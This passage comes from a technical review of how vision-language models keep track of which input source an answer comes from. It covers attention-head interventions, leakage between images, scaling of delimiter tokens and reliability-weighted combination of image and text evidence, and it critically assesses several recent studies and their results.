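| 1 | Dog | Horse, cat |
| 2 | Horse | Dog, cat |
| 3 | Cat | Dog, horse |

A score called V-measure gives the agreement between clusters and labels:

V = 2hc / (h + c)

h = 1 − H(label | cluster) / H(label)

Here H is uncertainty in bits. h is 1 if every cluster contains a single label. c has the same formula with labels and clusters exchanged, so it is 1 if every label stays in a single cluster. For the photos, both are 1, so V is 1. For the captions, three equally common labels give 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the cluster leaves two equally likely labels, or 1 bit, so h = 1 − 1/1.58 = 0.37. c and V are also 0.37.

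The clustering gap is V for the requested source minus V for the other source. In this example, the gap is 0.63 for a question about the photo and −0.63 for a question about the caption. The captions score above 0 only because a conflicting caption never has the photo's own label. With 20 equally common labels, this effect would shrink to about 0.02.

Across four models, five datasets and two kinds of question, the gap in the last layer correlated with accuracy at r = 0.94. Qwen2.5-VL shows the contrast most clearly:

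| Dataset | Question about | Clustering gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Image | 0.57 | 91.7% |
| Pascal VOC | Caption | 0.50 | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Image | −0.28 | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Caption | 0.81 | 98.4% |

On Pascal VOC, the hidden states regroup according to whether the question is about the image or the caption, but on CIFAR-100 they stay grouped by caption even when the question is about the image.

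The correlation is less informative than its size suggests. The model computes its answer from the last layer, so prompts that lead to the answer "horse" are likely to have similar hidden states there, whatever made the model choose "horse". The gap may therefore be little more than a second measurement of the answer. Earlier layers are better evidence, and Hua and colleagues report that the preference is visible from the middle layers on. Even there, a correlation can't show whether the grouping causes the answer or both result from something else.

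For CIFAR-100, the other cause could again be the small size of the photos. The conflict probe was nearly perfect on this dataset too, but detecting a random mismatch takes less information than naming the object. For example, a blurry photo of an animal is enough to rule out "truck" but not to decide between "cat" and "dog".

### Turning single heads up and down

To look for causes, Hua and colleagues changed individual attention heads. Attention in each layer consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own weights, and the layer adds up their outputs. The researchers multiplied one head's output by a factor α:

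attention output = other heads + α · this head

At α = 1 the model is unchanged, at α = 0 the head contributes nothing, and a negative α reverses its contribution. The experiment covered 21 values of α from −10 to 10 on Qwen2.5-VL, always at the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. The test set had 100 conflicting image-caption pairs from Pascal VOC, each with one question about the image and one about the caption.

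Some heads, which Hua and colleagues call router heads, favour whichever source the question names. Raising α for these heads made the model more accurate on both questions, and lowering it made the model choose between the sources more or less at random. Promotion heads always favour the same source. Turning up an image promotion head produces more answers about the image, even when the question is about the caption, and turning up a caption promotion head does the opposite. In terms of the earlier calculation, a router head changes binding and a promotion head mainly changes bias.

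The researchers then took head 14 in layer 11, a router head identified using Pascal VOC, and multiplied its output by 10 on all five datasets. The binding column again counts every wrong answer as coming from the other source.

| Dataset | Correct about the image | Correct about the caption | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 91.7% → 95.2% | 86.0% → 92.3% | 0.78 → 0.88 |
| ImageNet100 | 88.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 88.3% | 0.75 → 0.80 |
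| CIFAR-10 | 34.5% → 44.5% | 98.3% → 98.1% | 0.33 → 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4% → 40.6% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 0.30 → 0.38 |
| CUB-Color | 59.4% → 60.8% | 78.1% → 73.2% | 0.38 → 0.34 |

Binding improved on every dataset except CUB-Color. Accuracy on image questions rose most on the two CIFAR datasets, by 9 to 10 points, but the model still got most of those questions wrong. An image promotion head did slightly better on CIFAR-10 image questions, at 47.5%, but lowered caption accuracy by about 8 points. On Pascal VOC, the same head cut caption accuracy from 86.0% to 55.0%.

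Hua and colleagues suggest that the head failed on CUB-Color because Qwen2.5-VL is poor at recognising the birds' colours, but that doesn't readily explain a loss on caption questions. The head may instead depend on the wording or type of question. CUB-Color is the only dataset that asks about a colour rather than an object, and it has its own caption and question templates, while the other four datasets share one set. The clustering gap for CUB-Color captions rose slightly while accuracy fell, so a larger gap doesn't guarantee better answers.

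### Is the head a lever or a necessary part?

The transfer results don't include a comparison in which randomly chosen heads are multiplied by 10. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show how much such comparisons matter. They took 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, chosen for attending to the part of an image that a question is about. They forced each set's attention onto one photo in a grid of four, and measured how much more likely the correct answer was when they forced it onto the right photo rather than a wrong one. None of the 12 sets clearly beat random sets from the same layers. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparison with a single random set could make almost any set look special or useless.

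Stopping the heads from attending to the image gave clearer results. Blocking two of the 12 sets in this way did far more damage than blocking any of 250 random sets. Kadir and Sonntag selected heads by where they attend rather than by their effect on answers, so their result doesn't refute the findings about router heads. But multiplying a head by 10 mainly shows that it can change the answer, not that the model normally needs it. Hua and colleagues also tried α = 0, which removes the head, but they classify heads by the trend over the whole range of α. The label "router" is therefore not a measure of how much worse the model performs without the head.

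Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, tested both removing and amplifying attention heads, with random heads for comparison. They used conflicting images and texts from MC² and told the model which source to follow. They first blocked attention between parts of the prompt in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Blocking it from the sources to the instruction made the models much worse at following the request, while blocking it from the sources directly to the answer had little effect. Within the instruction, only the part that specified the source mattered; a request to answer in a single word played almost no role, even though it was just as close to the answer.

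The model seems to choose the source at those words. In the deep layers, the hidden states there favoured the requested answer in over 95% of the cases that the model got right, compared with about half in the shallow layers. In the layers where the choice forms, these states also agreed with those at the answer position over 90% of the time, including when the model chose the wrong source. Many errors must therefore have occurred before the model began to answer.

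Zhang and colleagues then removed the outputs of 40 heads, about 5% of the total, at the instruction tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On examples the model had originally answered correctly, this reduced how often it followed requests for the text by around 60%. Removing 40 random heads had little effect. Amplifying the top 30 heads corrected up to about 60% of the failures. Removing 30 heads barely affected general abilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.3% to 66.9%.

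These results support the idea that a small share of heads controls the selection, but they also limit the role of router heads. Only five of the top 40 heads were the same for requests about the image and requests about the text, and removing just those five changed almost nothing. Removing five heads will usually have less effect than removing 40, so removing five of the others would have been a better control. Still, if one modality-neutral switch controlled most of the selection, removing the shared heads should have done noticeable harm. The remaining heads are not necessarily promotion heads either, because they may support the text only when the instruction is about the text, whereas a promotion head would always support it.

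### When the rival source is memory

A similar diagnosis comes from conflicts between an image and a model's prior knowledge. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters on images such as a blue banana. A model that answers "yellow" may have failed to detect the blue, or it may have detected it but answered from prior knowledge of bananas.

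Linear probes could detect the visual attribute after 10% of the layers. Their AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, was over 0.86 in every model and over 0.99 by the middle layers. The probes' confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to answer correctly or not. The average distance between the hidden states for the altered and normal images was 0.81 to 1.20 times as large for correct answers as for wrong ones, so changing the colour didn't have a consistently smaller effect on the hidden states when the model answered wrongly. This agrees with the results of Hua and colleagues' label probes.

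The evidence about the choice itself is weaker. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues count an example as a success when the final layer prefers the visible colour over the expected one. Across seven models, success correlated at 0.847 with the strength of that preference and at only 0.198 with the distance measure. A model with a larger average preference will almost inevitably have more successes, so the 0.847 correlation explains very little.

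Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also replaced the model's hidden states for an image of a blue banana with those for a yellow one at a single layer. Replacing the states of all tokens changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the expected one. Replacing only the last token's state changed 0% to 1%, while replacing only the image tokens' states had nearly the full effect in most models. They take this as causal evidence that the layer mediates the decision. However, using the states for a yellow banana removes the conflict, because the colour in the image now matches the model's knowledge. The experiment shows that the answer depends on colour information still held in the image tokens at that layer, but not how the model weighs this information against memory.

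Adding a vector to push the models towards the visible colour raised accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points, even at the best of five layers. In InternVL2, the vector worked best at layer 3 and had almost no effect at the layer where the visible colour normally overtakes the expected one. The layer where a decision shows up is therefore not necessarily the best one for changing it.

Another probing study, *Bigger Is Not Better*, also concludes that models encode the image and then fail to act on it. But the two studies disagree about the effect of model size, so their shared diagnosis doesn't settle which models will fail. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that larger versions usually followed the image more often, while *Bigger Is Not Better* reports that reliance on prior knowledge grows with model size across six model families.

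Nooralahzadeh and colleagues always asked about the image, so they couldn't test whether a model changes sources on request. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* by showing models a blue strawberry and asking either what colour it is "here" or what colour a strawberry "usually" is. With a normal red strawberry in the picture, five models answered the "usually" question correctly at least 91% of the time. With conflicting pictures, their accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because they often reported what the picture showed even though they had the knowledge to answer correctly.

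Hua and colleagues changed router heads and observed the answers, so Lietzow and colleagues understate the earlier evidence when they call it correlational. But Lietzow and colleagues tested more directly whether the heads are necessary. They selected 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads by copying outputs between the two questions, then removed those that helped to carry over the answer. They used only examples where the model had answered both questions correctly. Removing the heads switched 68% to 96% of answers from memory to the visible colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% in the other direction.

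A router head should serve both requests equally, but these heads don't. The model seems to report what the picture shows by default and to need extra processing to report what it remembers. The size of the asymmetry depends partly on how the researchers selected the heads. When they selected heads by changing the picture instead of the question, removing those heads changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the visible colour.

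## Telling apart sources of the same kind

In the conflicts so far, an image competed with a caption or the model's memory. When every input is a photo, that difference disappears. Suppose a prompt contains three photos: a dog in a red collar, an empty kitchen and a cat on a sofa. To answer "What does the third image show?", the model has to use the markers around each photo or the photo's position. Knowing which tokens are image tokens doesn't help, because all three photos come from the same encoder. Several texts in one prompt raise the same problem, which is why the models that Hua and colleagues tested needed a marker to find "the caption" or "the document" but hardly needed one to find "the text".

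If the model answers that the third image shows a cat in a red collar, it has moved a detail from the first image to the third. This error is called cross-image information leakage.

### Details that move between images

The term "cross-image information leakage" comes from *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one example, a model correctly described a photo of yellow tulips on its own. With a photo of red roses next to it, the model chose "yellow tulips and red roses" instead. In another example, the wrong answer changed with the second photo, from blue irises to sunflowers.

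They also tested 500 pairs of images with three possible captions: one for the image being asked about, one for the other image, and one that merged the two. With a single image, Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the correct caption. With both images, the probabilities of all three captions centred near one third. A model that was merely confused by the second image would produce the same result, so the flower examples are more specific evidence of leakage, though there are only a few.

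Processing images together also made their hidden states more alike than processing them separately. When the researchers added noise to the other images, the similarity fell almost to the level for separate processing, so the increase depended on what those images showed.

Many questions require comparing images, so keeping the images completely apart isn't a solution. On MIRB, a test of reasoning across images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.5% when it processed the images together and 38.2% when it answered for each image separately and then combined the answers. A good marker therefore has to show which tokens belong together without isolating them from the rest.

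Even strong models find it hard to say which image contains something. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, gave 29 models questions about sets of two to ten photos. On average, the models got 34.2% right when picking the photo that matched a description, their lowest result for any type of question. For descriptions that combine an object with an attribute, such as "red car", the figure was 26.7%. Min and colleagues conclude that models can often tell that a set contains a red car but not which photo it is in. Guessing may explain part of the difference, since a guess is more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question about the whole set than when picking one photo out of ten.

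### How a delimiter groups its image

Wrapper tokens that separate several images are also called delimiters. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* examines how they tag their images by splitting the earlier attention sum into two parts:

update(q) = Σ p(q, d) · v(d) + Σ p(q, j) · v(j)

The first sum covers the delimiters d, and the second covers all other tokens j that token q can attend to. The first sum supplies the tag, which differs between photos because each photo's tokens give much more weight to their own delimiter than to other photos' delimiters.

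The attention maps fit this account. With delimiters, the maps show a triangular block for each photo, because the photo's tokens attend strongly to earlier tokens in the same photo. The blocks disappear without the delimiters or with other special tokens in their place. Some attention between photos remains even with the delimiters.

The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results under different changes on Mantis, a benchmark with several images per question. The last column is calculated from a test size of 217 questions, which is consistent with all the percentages.

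| Change to the prompt or hidden states | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.91% | 130 |
| Delimiters removed | 53.46% | 116 |
| Other special tokens in their place | 53.92% | 117 |
| Other special tokens in their place, scaled up | 53.00% | 115 |
| No delimiters, but a time position for each image | 53.92% | 117 |
| Delimiters and a time position for each image | 62.21% | 135 |
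| Delimiters scaled up | 63.13% | 137 |
| First token of the prompt scaled up | 60.37% | 131 |

The paper's text gives the loss from removing or replacing the delimiters as approximately 10 percentage points, but its results show about 6. The 10 may be a relative figure, since 6.45 points is 10.8% of 59.91.

Replacing the delimiters was almost as harmful as removing them, so a special token separates images only if the model has learned that role in training. Numbering the images like frames of a video helped when the delimiters were there, but without them the model answered only one more question correctly, so position doesn't make up for their loss.

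How much a model uses position may also depend on its training. According to *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), turning a language model into a vision-language model makes its binding more symbolic and less positional. In the same paper, the exact binding strategy varied with the vision encoder and even with the random starting weights.

### Making the delimiters stronger

The proposed remedy is to multiply the hidden states of the delimiters by a factor λ greater than 1 and leave all other tokens as they are:

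new hidden state = λ · old hidden state

This makes the delimiters attract more attention, which leaves less for the tokens of other images because attention weights add up to one. It also makes the vector v(d) larger, which strengthens the shared tag. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, attention from the third image to the first two fell by about half, while attention within the third image hardly changed.

Scaling only the keys, which makes the delimiters attract more attention, raised the number of correct answers on Mantis by six. Scaling only the values, which strengthens the tag, raised it by three. Attracting attention may therefore matter more than tagging, though a difference of three questions is weak evidence. Scaling in the first four layers gave the full gain, but scaling in layers 22 to 25 lowered accuracy to 54.84%.

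Across nine models and four benchmarks, scores rose in 33 of 36 cases, but 22 of those gains were smaller than one point. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 63.57% to 63.05% on MIRB and gained only one question on Mantis. The 3B model gained seven questions, but two measurements of its Mantis score without any remedy differ by ten. Park and colleagues report 55.30%, compared with 59.91% in the table, and warn that such baselines depend on the prompt and the settings.

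The results on MuirBench, which has 2,600 questions, are more convincing. Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 37.31% to 42.42% and the 7B model from 45.23% to 48.15%. The four InternVL3 models changed by less than a point, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the model. LLaVA-OneVision has no wrapper tokens, but scaling the line breaks between its images raised the 7B version from 62.21% to 64.06% on Mantis. That gain is only four questions, but it suggests an ordinary character can act as a delimiter if the model has learned to use it as one.

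### When the model knows which image to use

Separating images better may also leave the larger problem unsolved. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added up to five irrelevant photos to questions that a single photo can answer. Five extra photos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 13.1 points, and telling the model which photo to use recovered only 2.3 of those points. Accuracy returned to normal only when the researchers removed the other photos after the model had picked the right one.

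This model could usually find the right photo. On one dataset, it picked the right one out of six 99.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% for LLaVA-OneVision. The longer prompt wasn't the main cause of the loss, since adding five solid black images lowered scores by an average of 3.2 points across three models, compared with 13.3 for real photos. Identifying a source and keeping other sources out of the answer are therefore separate abilities, and a test that only has the model pick an image would not measure the second.

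To find out how the irrelevant photos affect the answer, Huynh and colleagues blocked attention in layers 9 to 17 of Qwen2.5-VL:

| Blocked connection | Failures corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| From irrelevant photos to text tokens | 47% | 5% |
| Into each image from everything before it | 10% | 57% |

Much of the interference seems to pass through the words of the question, which take in information from every photo. Scaling the delimiters has little effect on this route, since it lowers attention from text to images by only about 10%. The rows aren't entirely comparable, because blocking everything before an image removes more than the other images. That may explain some of the damage, but the 47% in the first row doesn't depend on the comparison.

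Blocking the first route isn't a general remedy, because the words of a question like "Which of these dogs is larger?" need information from several photos. Huynh and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to give similar answers with and without the irrelevant photos. With five irrelevant photos present, the fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 16 points on a score that requires the right answer for every rotation of the options.

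### Several documents, several tables

The delimiter study also tested scaling on text-only language models. In one test, a row of vertical bars separated news articles, and the researchers scaled the hidden states of that separator. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person.

| Task | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising articles, WCEP-10 (ROUGE-1) | 27.30 → 27.52 | 29.74 → 29.77 |
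| Summarising articles, MultiNews (ROUGE-1) | 37.16 → 37.24 | 37.18 → 37.19 |
| Questions about several tables, TQABench (accuracy) | 37.38% → 37.84% | 37.50% → 38.14% |

For these tasks, the researchers chose the scaling settings on the test set, which could by itself produce gains this small. They highlight that the scaled 3B model beats the unscaled 7B model on tables, but the two models were only 0.12 points apart before scaling.

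Summaries are also a poor test of whether a model can tell its sources apart. A good summary of several articles about the same event has to merge them, and ROUGE-1 doesn't penalise a model for attributing a fact to the wrong article. A fairer test would check whether the model can identify what one article reports when another contradicts it, as the retrieval task does for images and captions.

### What the model wrote and what it was given

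A conversation also contains text from two sources, the user and the model. In research on human memory, reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of this ability for six open language models. The model either repeated the second word of a pair supplied by the user or made up the second word itself. It then had to state where the second word came from.

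When asked within the same trial whether a word was their own or supplied by the user, the models identified all of their own words. They correctly identified only 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the supplied ones when asked after a series of pairs, where chance was 50%. Role tags alone can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of word appear in the model's own turns. To recognise a supplied word, the model has to connect it with the user's earlier message.

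Some conversations included feedback on whether each answer was right. The earlier calculation of binding and bias also works here, with "supplied" and "own" in place of image and caption:

| | Supplied words correct | Own words correct | Binding | Bias toward "supplied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 0.13 | 0.00 |

On average, feedback removed the bias but didn't help the models tell the sources apart. But the models differed widely. Llama-3.3-70B distinguished the sources well with or without feedback, while Gemma-3-12B tended to give the opposite of the right answer after feedback.

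People also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they were given, but the parallel with the model may be superficial. Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum prompt length at the software's default. If a conversation exceeded it, the earliest pairs would have dropped out of the prompt, and the model could only have guessed.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) found that language models infer who wrote a message from its content and style as well as from its role tag.

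### Tracing an answer from outside

A user who wants to know where an answer came from doesn't have to rely on the model's own account. OmniTrace, a method by Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, uses attention to link each sentence of an answer to passages, images or seconds of audio and video:

score = Σ a(t, i)

Here a(t, i) is the attention from token t of the sentence to position i of the source, averaged over the last third of the layers. The sum runs over all tokens of the sentence and all positions of the source. OmniTrace labels a source as evidence if its score is at least 1.5 times the average score of the other sources of the same kind, so it compares passages only with passages and images only with images.

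To check the labels, Yan and colleagues hid the highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the model's answer became than when they hid random ones. They did the same with sources chosen by leave-one-out, a much slower method that hides each source in turn. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding OmniTrace's sources had 77% of the effect of hiding leave-one-out's for audio, 95% for documents with images and 96% for video. On documents with MiniCPM-o 4.5, it had only about a quarter of the effect until the researchers trained the weights of the attention heads.

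Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's own citations were less useful. When asked to cite its sources, it gave a valid citation in 82% of answers about documents but only 38% for audio and 31% for video. Of the 120 audio answers that named a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions. Asking for citations also lowered accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%. However, the passages and video seconds that MiniCPM-o 4.5 cited mattered more than the ones OmniTrace chose.

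Leakage could cause OmniTrace to identify the wrong source. If information about the dog's red collar has already entered the hidden states of the cat photo, the model may attend mostly to the cat photo when it writes about "the cat's red collar", and OmniTrace would label that photo as the source. OmniTrace would also miss information that travels through the words of the question, because it doesn't count the question as a possible source. Hiding the dog photo and checking whether the collar disappears from the answer would reveal the error in both cases.

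## How the reliability of each source sets its influence

A question that names no source, such as "Which animal is it?" for the dog photo with the horse caption, shows a model's modality preference. Studies of this preference have reached opposite conclusions, partly because counting how often a model follows a source doesn't show how much evidence that source provided.

### The dispute over text dominance

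Ailin Deng and others reported "blind faith in text" in *Words or Vision* (2025). They gave models an image with a text that was correct, corrupted or irrelevant. When the image and a relevant text supported different answers, the models usually chose the text's answer more than half the time. Claude Haiku did so in 87% of cases in one condition. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text less often, but it followed corrupted text (29%) more than correct text (13%). Open models favoured the text more than proprietary models did, although both groups performed about equally well on standard benchmarks.

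Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) found in *Mixed Signals* that models sometimes favoured the image and sometimes the text. They built five datasets of mismatched images and texts on mathematics, science and descriptions of pictures. Models favoured the text on simple questions and moved towards the image as the questions became more complex. The share of answers that matched the image minus the share that matched the text ranged from +56.8 to −85.1 percentage points across models and tasks. If every answer had matched one of the two sources, 78% would have matched the image at one end of this range and 7% at the other.

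*When Modalities Conflict* (2025) relates such differences to how uncertain a model is about each source on its own. Across models and datasets, the more uncertain a model was about one source relative to the other, the less likely it was to follow that source. At the balance point, a model follows both sources equally often. If it reaches that point only when the photo is much harder to interpret than the caption, it has an inherent preference for photos. Near the balance point, the favoured answer switched repeatedly between the sources from one layer to the next.

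On this account, a model that can't make out the photo will follow the caption even if it has no general bias toward text. But the law gives only the direction of the effect, not whether the model combines the two sources or picks the clearer one.

### How people combine sight and touch

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* that research on human perception went through a similar dispute. Psychologists first explained conflicts between the senses by saying that one sense, usually vision, dominates. Researchers later blurred people's vision and found that touch could dominate instead.

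In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks showed that people combine vision and touch much as a statistician would, giving each sense a weight that depends on its reliability:

weight of vision = (1/σ_v²) / (1/σ_v² + 1/σ_t²)

Here σ_v and σ_t are the typical errors of vision and touch, and the two weights sum to 1. Suppose a block looks 50 mm high and feels 55 mm high, and the typical errors are 1 mm for vision and 2 mm for touch. Vision gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8, so the combined estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51 mm. If blur raises the error of vision to 4 mm and the error of touch stays the same, the weight of touch rises to 0.8 and the estimate moves to 54 mm.

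If the errors are independent and neither sense is biased, no other weighted average has a smaller expected squared error. Researchers therefore call an observer who follows the rule an ideal observer. People don't always match it, and some studies needed an extra term for a general bias towards vision.

### The same idea for a choice between two answers

"Dog" and "horse" have no average, so Barua and colleagues work with log-odds:

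score = log [P(horse) / P(dog)]

A positive score favours the caption's answer (horse), and a negative score favours the photo's (dog). A score of +3.0 means odds of about 20 to 1 for the horse, and −1.5 means odds of about 4.5 to 1 for the dog.

By Bayes' rule, the score with both sources in the prompt is the evidence from the two together plus a prior, which is the model's score for the question alone. Barua and colleagues then assume that, given the answer, the text and the image are independent evidence. The probability of seeing both is then a product, and the logarithm turns it into a sum:

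score with both = text evidence + image evidence + prior

The text evidence can't be observed directly, but it equals the score with only the text in the prompt minus the prior. The image evidence can be calculated the same way. The scores for the question alone, the question with text, and the question with the image are therefore enough to predict the score for the question with both.

This version assumes that each source counts as much in combination as it does alone. To allow for a bias, Barua and colleagues add two weights:

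score with both = w_T × text evidence + w_V × image evidence + prior

Suppose the caption provides evidence of +3.0 for the horse, the photo provides −1.5, the prior is 0, and the weights are 0.6 for text and 1.0 for the image. The score is 0.6 × 3.0 − 1.0 × 1.5 = +0.3, which gives the horse a probability of 57%. The model follows the text even though it gives more weight to the image. With equal weights of 1, the score would be +1.5 and the probability 82%, so the lower weight on text reduces the horse's probability, but not enough to outweigh the caption's stronger evidence.

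The weights in this formula are the same for clear and blurry photos. Blurring a photo reduces its influence by moving its evidence closer to zero, so the model doesn't need a separate estimate of each source's reliability.

### Testing the additive rule

Barua and colleagues tested the rule on 2,765 questions, each with an image and a short passage that support different answers. The images were scanned documents (DocVQA), everyday photos (VQAv2) and real-world scenes (RealworldQA). The researchers used six levels of blur for each image and replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in each passage with random ones, in steps of 20%. Combining every blur level with every replacement level gave 36 versions of each question.

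All four VLMs relied more on the image when the passage was corrupted and more on the passage when the image was blurred. With clean inputs, preferences varied even within one model. Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the image on documents and towards the text on real-world scenes. A two-pixel blur was enough to reverse its preference on documents. The researchers had shrunk the documents to about a fifteenth of their original pixel count on average, so small print was probably hard to read even before the blur.

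They fitted the two weights for each model and dataset using only the 11 versions in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the scores for new questions in the 25 versions where both were degraded. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores that a rule accounts for, averaged over the three datasets.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
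|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus an interaction term | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| The same, with a free prior weight and constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Adding an interaction term, which would let the passage's influence depend on how strongly the image favours an answer, made almost no difference. This supports the simple sum. In a related test, a random forest, which can fit almost any pattern, also gained at most 0.015.

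Barua and colleagues conclude from the first row that models blend the sources instead of following the more confident one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the rule in the first row has no fitted weights. It is fairer to compare it with the second row, which has none either. In that comparison, the advantage of adding is only 0.03 for three of the four models. Adding was also better for every model and dataset on a second measure, which compares the predicted and actual probabilities of the two answers. Blending is therefore still the more likely explanation, but a version of "follow the more confident source" with its own fitted weights would be a stronger alternative.

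The weights also predicted the effects of other kinds of damage. In a second set of tests, the researchers blacked out a growing share of the pixels and had a language model write progressively vaguer passages. For a photo of a skier, the original passage said the brand name "Rossignol" was clearly visible on the skis. Later versions mentioned faint lettering, then French sports gear, and finally no brand. The researchers measured the evidence from these new inputs and found that the old weights predicted the scores about as well as newly fitted ones. The largest difference among the four models was for Qwen3.5-4B, where R² was 0.79 with the old weights and 0.81 with new ones.

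This test used the same questions and datasets as before, so it doesn't show that a model has one pair of weights for every task. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weight on text was 1.06 times the weight on the image for documents but 1.45 times for everyday photos.

### Strong evidence or heavy weighting

Separating weights from evidence lets us ask why a model follows the text. The table shows the range over the three datasets, with evidence measured on clean inputs.

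| Model | Weight on text ÷ weight on image | Text evidence ÷ image evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06–1.45 | 1.36–2.66 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56–0.68 | 1.44–2.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.96–1.27 | 1.41–3.77 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56–0.65 | 1.86–3.07 |

The text provided stronger evidence than the image in every case, but only Qwen2.5-VL-3B consistently gave text more weight. Qwen3.5-4B gave the image more weight on all three datasets. On documents, that extra weight was just enough to offset the stronger text, leaving the weighted text evidence at 0.95 times the weighted image evidence. On real-world scenes the ratio was 1.94, so the model leaned towards the text.

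Barua and colleagues acknowledge that the text evidence is stronger largely because of how the questions were made. The passage states the answer outright, whereas the model has to find it in the image. Some images also weren't clear evidence for their intended answer. With only the clean image in the prompt, the models favoured the image's answer in 69% to 91% of cases, compared with 92% to 96% for the passages. Given only the image, Gemma-3-4B failed to favour the intended answer for almost a third of real-world scenes. In such cases, a model that then gives the passage's answer isn't overriding evidence from the image.

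The finding of blind faith in text can still be accurate as a description, because users will often put a plain statement next to a complicated image, and models will often follow the statement. But how often they follow it can't show that they have a general bias towards text. Similarly, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a shift towards images on complex questions, which could mean that models extract less evidence from complex text or that they give it less weight. Measuring the evidence models extract from each source alone would distinguish these two explanations.

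In two of three model families, larger models gave somewhat more weight to images. The ratio for Gemma 3 fell from 0.96–1.27 at 4 billion parameters to 0.80–0.90 at 12 billion, and the ratio for Qwen2.5-VL fell to about 1 at 7 billion. The ratio for Qwen3.5 hardly changed.

Measurement noise also affects the weights. A regression underestimates the effect of imprecisely measured variables, so if the image scores are noisier than the text scores, the weight on the image will look too small. Averaging over many questions before fitting reduces this noise. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on real-world scenes, averaging lowered the ratio from 1.44 to 1.09, so most of its apparent bias towards text there may be an artefact of noise. The ratios for Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash stayed well below 1 with or without averaging.

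The scores come from the probabilities a model gives to two supplied answers, which isn't quite what users see. When the researchers let the models reason and then choose between two options, the choice agreed with the score in 75% to 82% of cases, excluding those where swapping the option letters changed the answer. Gemma 3 was very sensitive to format. It might write "No" while giving almost no probability to "no", so the researchers had to start its answer with "The answer is". This sensitivity may be one reason the rule fits Gemma 3 less well.

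The image also came before the passage in every prompt. Input order can change which source a model prefers, so the fitted weights may partly reflect the advantage of coming first or last.

### Comparing models with an ideal observer

The fitted weights describe what models do, but not what they should do. Comparing a model with an ideal observer requires a task whose answer is a quantity with measurable errors. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* used the position of a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1. The image showed the marker with six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the position at six levels of precision, either exactly or as an interval such as "between 0.3 and 0.5". The two cues disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10, and the answers showed how much weight the model gave each one.

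The researchers first measured each model's errors with one cue at a time and used those errors to calculate the ideal weights. In all six VLMs, the weight on the image rose with its ideal weight. The slope is the rise in actual weight per unit rise in ideal weight, so a slope of 1 means perfect adjustment and 0 means none.

| Model | Slope, sentence as a bell curve | Slope, sentence as a strict interval |
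|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

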